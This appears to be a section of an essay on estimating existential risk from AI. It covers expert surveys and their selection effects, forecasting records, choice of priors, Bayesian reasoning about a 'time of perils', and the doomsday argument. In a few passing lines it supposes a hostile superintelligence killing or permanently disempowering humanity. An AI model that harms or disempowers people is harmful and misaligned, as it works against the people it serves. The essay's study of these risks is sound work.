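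Hardly any of these questions separate the danger of a singularity from the danger after it. If a singularity came in 2060, an estimate for 2100 would combine the two and leave out every later century. Two specialists could both give 6 per cent even if one expected the same risk to continue forever and the other expected it to vanish in 2101. If we pessimistically assume that the risk is constant, 6 per cent by 2100 is about 7.6 per cent per century, and humanity has a half-life of about nine centuries.

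The 2023 question had no end date, so in principle it covered even the distant future. An answer of 5 per cent meant a 95 per cent chance that AI never destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. Any constant risk eventually ends in catastrophe, so someone who gave that answer and expected no other disaster would have to think the risk from AI will shrink towards zero fairly quickly, which is close to the safety claim.

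Probably few researchers meant this. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, about a quarter of respondents got a version of the question that added "within a hundred years", and their median was also 5 per cent. Either researchers think nearly all the danger from AI will come in the next century, or they didn't pay much attention to the end date.

The surveys also use different definitions of catastrophe. *Bloomberg*, a Greek news article on Insider.gr, reports that in late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI killing at least 10 per cent of the world's population. That definition includes a disaster humanity could recover from but excludes a permanent tyranny that killed nobody. Respondents at the 2026 summit understood the same question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely and not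 necessarily bad.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The result adds little independent evidence, since the models learned from what people have written.

### Who answers and how they are asked

Many of the highest estimates come from people who chose to work on the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. In a series of interviews with people from AI companies, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. According to SMARTmania, the interviewers found people through their own contacts and admit that the sample is not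 representative.

Critics of the 2026 summit survey raised the same problem, that people who think the risk is small have less reason to become leaders in AI safety, so surveys of these leaders will tend to produce high estimates. One critic added that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and, before polling them, had recommended essays by influential members of the same circle. An organiser replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the essays.

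Selection can have a large effect on a field's median estimate even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 9,000 people think existential risk is 1 per cent and 1,000 think it is 50 per cent. If 1 per cent of the unworried people and 20 per cent of the worried ones join the field, the field will have 90 members who say 1 per cent and 200 who say 50 per cent. The median would be 1 per cent in the population and 50 per cent in the field. In a real case of such a difference, people at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of about 50 per cent on almost the same question that AI researchers had answered with 5 per cent.

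This does not show that the high estimates are wrong, because some people join the field after studying the arguments and finding them convincing. Selection can also lower estimates, because someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone might refuse to help build it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field.

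AI Impacts has a fairly good answer to the charge that worried people produced its survey results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in 2023, saying in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many others had refused for that reason, the estimates of risk would be too high. But the invitation did not mention risk, and 95 per cent of people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. Campaigners therefore probably didn't produce the figure, but it also looks less like the result of expertise.

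Other surveys measure attitudes that are easy to mistake for probabilities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that extinction was not researchers' main worry when they could answer in their own words. A person can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about harms that are already happening. Sandle (2026) writes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. They might want that whether they put the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

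Estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on the format in which people answer. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement says that the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, than when they answered in percentages. This may be because people mostly see percentages in contexts such as elections and long odds in lotteries. An employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised its researchers. The employee expected a smaller effect among specialists and superforecasters, but nobody in the discussion knew how much smaller. This matters for the safety claim because it depends on later risk being tiny, and people seem to be worst at expressing tiny probabilities.

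### The record of long-range forecasts

Few studies have tested forecasts that look more than a few years ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the short run. So some long-range forecasting is possible, but the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and a singularity would bring rapid change.

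The 2022 tournament makes it possible to test some of the same people who estimated extinction risk. Clancy writes that specialists and superforecasters made forecasts alone, debated them within their own group, and then joined mixed groups. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, but few changed their minds.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram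 in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Individually, neither group did better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that present trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But a rule that predicts no change does well in ordinary times and fails when something unprecedented happens, so its success is no reason to expect the future after a singularity to be like the past.

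People's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no connection with their views on risk by 2100. The institute had hoped to use that accuracy to decide whose long-term estimates to trust, so a large disagreement remains unresolved. Clancy estimates that, for the new biological dangers he studied, the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do.

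Waiting until 2100 won't show which forecast was best either. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare them. If it survives, a forecast of a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction will score better than one of 20 per cent, even if the evidence justified 20 per cent. The tournament partly avoided this problem by also rewarding participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk, but being good at predicting other people's answers doesn't make their own estimates accurate, since the whole group could be wrong.

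### Why "anything could happen" gives no probability

Someone who trusts none of these estimates can't conclude that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving just because anything could happen after a singularity. That figure treats extinction and survival as equally likely because nobody knows which will happen, but people can divide up the possibilities in other ways that look just as fair.

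| What the person treats as equally likely | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| Extinction and survival | 50% |
| Every number of survivors from zero to eight billion | 1 in 8 billion |
| Life and death for each person, independently | practically nil |

A person could also take Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe and add "no catastrophe" as a fifth possibility. If all five were equally likely, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be 80 per cent. The estimate changes between these calculations only because the possibilities are divided differently, without any new evidence about the future.

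Each of them also rests on an assumption about the world. Treating every number of survivors as equally likely means assuming that a disaster is as likely to leave exactly four billion people alive as to leave nobody. That assumption would not fit many disasters. For example, a hostile superintelligence able to kill half of humanity could probably kill the rest, although a few people might survive in remote places.

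The same difficulty affects later risk. Suppose someone knows only that the risk per century will be constant and between 0.01 and 10 per cent. If they spread their credence evenly over the percentages, the chance that the risk is below 0.1 per cent is less than 1 per cent, and civilisation has about a 10 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. If they instead treat each factor of ten as equally likely, the chance that the risk is below 0.1 per cent is one in three, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 58 per cent.

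Few people have no evidence at all about the outcome. Anyone who thinks that deliberately building a hostile superintelligence would be worse than trying to build a friendly one has some. They can use that evidence and still admit that they are very uncertain.

### When risk seems to fall but does not

One way to be uncertain without treating everything as equally likely is to give some credence to each of several possible worlds. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that existential risk is 20 per cent per century and always will be. They give the other 10 per cent to a world in which it is always 0.01 per cent. Their expected risk for the first century is

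0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 0.01% ≈ 18%

If humanity survives, the safe world becomes more likely, because survival is what that world would lead people to expect. After *n* centuries, the odds of the dangerous world against the safe one are

(0.9 × 0.8ⁿ) : (0.1 × 0.9999ⁿ)

| Centuries survived | Credence in the dangerous world | Expected risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 18% |
| 5 | 75% | 15% |
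| 10 | 49% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 0.23% |
| 50 | 0.013% | 0.013% |

The expected risk falls by a factor of more than a thousand, although risk is constant in both worlds. Similarly, if most light bulbs in a batch are faulty and soon burn out, those still working after a year will be mostly good, though no bulb has improved. The same effect could partly explain why the Clancy forecasts for natural pandemics imply that the yearly risk will fall after 2050.

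An expert who estimates a high risk for this century and a much lower one for survivors in the distant future may therefore just be unsure whether our world is high-risk or low-risk, rather than predicting a time of perils.

In this example, humanity has a 9.9 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, and almost all of it comes from the safe world. Assuming an 18 per cent risk in every century instead would give a chance of about one in 400 million. This estimate depends almost entirely on the credence given to the safe world. Doubling that credence from 10 to 20 per cent would double the chance of lasting 10,000 years, while halving the dangerous world's risk from 20 to 10 per cent per century would add only about 0.002 percentage points.

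The distinction also changes how much good people can do by reducing risk. In Thorstad's simple model, where every century has the same value, the expected future in this mixture is worth about 1,000 centuries. But cutting this century's risk by a tenth in both worlds adds only a tenth of a century, because most of the expected value lies in the safe world, which has hardly any risk to cut, and in the dangerous world the people saved this century would soon face the same risk again. In a real time of perils, with two dangerous centuries and the same later risk of 0.01 per cent, the same cut would add 160 centuries.

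Surviving a singularity would give some evidence about whether humanity was safe afterwards. Suppose there is an even chance that developers understand how to control AI. If they do, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the transition and will be safe afterwards. If they do not, it has a 30 per cent chance of getting through by luck and will remain in danger. The survivors should then be 75 per cent confident that they are safe. If the chance of getting through by luck were 80 per cent, they should be only 53 per cent confident, because survival would be almost as likely without that understanding as with it.

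### Relying on a small probability of safety

In discussion with readers of his work on the time of perils, Thorstad accepted that even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting safety could make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable in his models. But he gave several reasons not to end the argument at that point.

He does not expect any single objection to defeat longtermism. Suppose the best way of helping the far future seems 10¹⁵ times as good as the best way of helping people now. A one in 100,000 credence in the time of perils reduces that to 10¹⁰ times. Doubts about whether the right moral theory gives the far future so much weight, or whether the future would be good, reduce it further. Longtermism might survive all of these, but it would then take far less additional doubt to defeat it.

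He also pointed out that the estimate depends heavily on which hypothesis is given a small chance of being true. If risk fell to 0.01 per cent per century and stayed there, civilisation would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years. That chance would drop to about 1 per cent if risk returned to its present level of 20 per cent in one century out of every fifty, perhaps because of a new weapon or a reckless leader. Thorstad thinks that without superintelligence, the second hypothesis is much easier to believe.

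His strongest point is that even a small probability needs an argument. Few things in nature rise, soon fall almost to zero and then stay there forever. Before hearing any reason to expect existential risk to follow this pattern, he would put the chance below one in a million, and perhaps below one in a billion.

One reader thought even a credence of one in 100,000 was far too confident and offered Thorstad a bet. Thorstad would pay $2,000 if, within ten years, he came to think the time of perils more likely than not. Otherwise, the reader would pay him $1. Someone whose credence is one in 100,000 should give at most a one in 50,000 chance that good evidence will ever raise it to one half. If the chance were higher, their credence should already be higher. At those odds, the bet would cost Thorstad at most four cents on average and would almost certainly win him a dollar.

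The bet is a good test of such extreme confidence, since philosophers probably change their minds about large questions more than once in 50,000 times. Another reader objected that Thorstad might change his mind because opinion around him had shifted, not because of new evidence. But rejecting one in a million does not justify giving the safe world 10 per cent credence, which would still require an explanation of what would keep the risk down.

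### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is a reason to lower the credence in survival without examining any particular danger. Suppose one box contains tickets numbered from 1 to 10 and another contains tickets numbered from 1 to 10,000. Somebody picks a box by tossing a coin, draws a ticket and gets number 7. The ticket almost certainly came from the small box, because drawing a 7 is a thousand times as likely from that box as from the other.

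The argument treats a person's place in the order of human births as a ticket of this kind. Roughly 120 billion people have been born so far. Someone alive today has an ordinary place in the order if 200 billion people will ever be born, but a surprisingly early one if the total will be 200 trillion. On this argument, people should therefore think a short future more likely than they otherwise would.

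Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, give the calculation. Let *L* be the credence in a long future before considering birth order, and *R* the number of times more people a long future would contain than a short one. After learning that they are early, a person's credence in a long future should be

*L* / [*L* + (1 − *L*) × *R*]

If *L* is 50 per cent and *R* is 1,000, the new credence is about one in 1,000. If *L* is 10 per cent, as in the example of the two worlds, the new credence is about one in 9,000. For a civilisation that settled the galaxy, *R* could easily be a billion, in which case hardly any argument for safety would be strong enough.

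The result is milder if the universe contains many civilisations and people should think of themselves as random members of all of them. Being early then suggests that long-lived civilisations are rare, because otherwise most people in the universe would live later in their civilisation's history. It does not show that this civilisation will be short-lived, because every civilisation has the same number of early members, whether or not it lasts. Gerig and colleagues show that if every fraction of long-lived civilisations from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely at first, and *R* is a million, humanity's chance of a long future falls from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent, compared with one in a million under the original argument.

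Even this version depends heavily on a person's starting assumptions. Gerig and colleagues compare two sets of assumptions about how many threats a civilisation must survive, with an even chance of surviving each. Under both, the expected number of threats is about three, and humanity has roughly a 40 per cent chance of a long future before considering birth order. (The paper puts these chances at about 80 per cent, twice what its formulas give.) Considering birth order lowers the chance to between 2 and 3 per cent if very large numbers of threats are extremely unlikely, and to about four in a million if they are only fairly unlikely and *R* is a billion. Nobody knows enough about threats to say which set of assumptions is better.

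The main objection to the doomsday argument is that it leaves out the evidence of a person's own existence. If a long future would contain a thousand times as many people as a short one, a given person arguably had a thousand times as many chances to exist in it. Their existence therefore multiplies the odds of the long future by a thousand, and being born early divides those odds by a thousand. The two effects cancel, so the person should keep their original credence.

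This reasoning relies on the self-indication assumption, which holds that people should treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which more people exist. Critics think this assumption justifies too much confidence. If two theories of the universe fitted every observation equally well, and one implied a trillion times as many people, anyone who accepted the assumption would be almost certain of that theory without further experiments. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagree among themselves about whether to accept the assumption.

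Even if the doomsday argument succeeds, it limits how many people will ever live, not how long humanity will last. A population of one million people who each lived for 80 years would have about 12,500 births a year and would take eight million years to add another 100 billion people. If the survivors of a singularity stopped ageing and had few children, they could last much longer than that without making anyone alive today unusually early in the order of human births.
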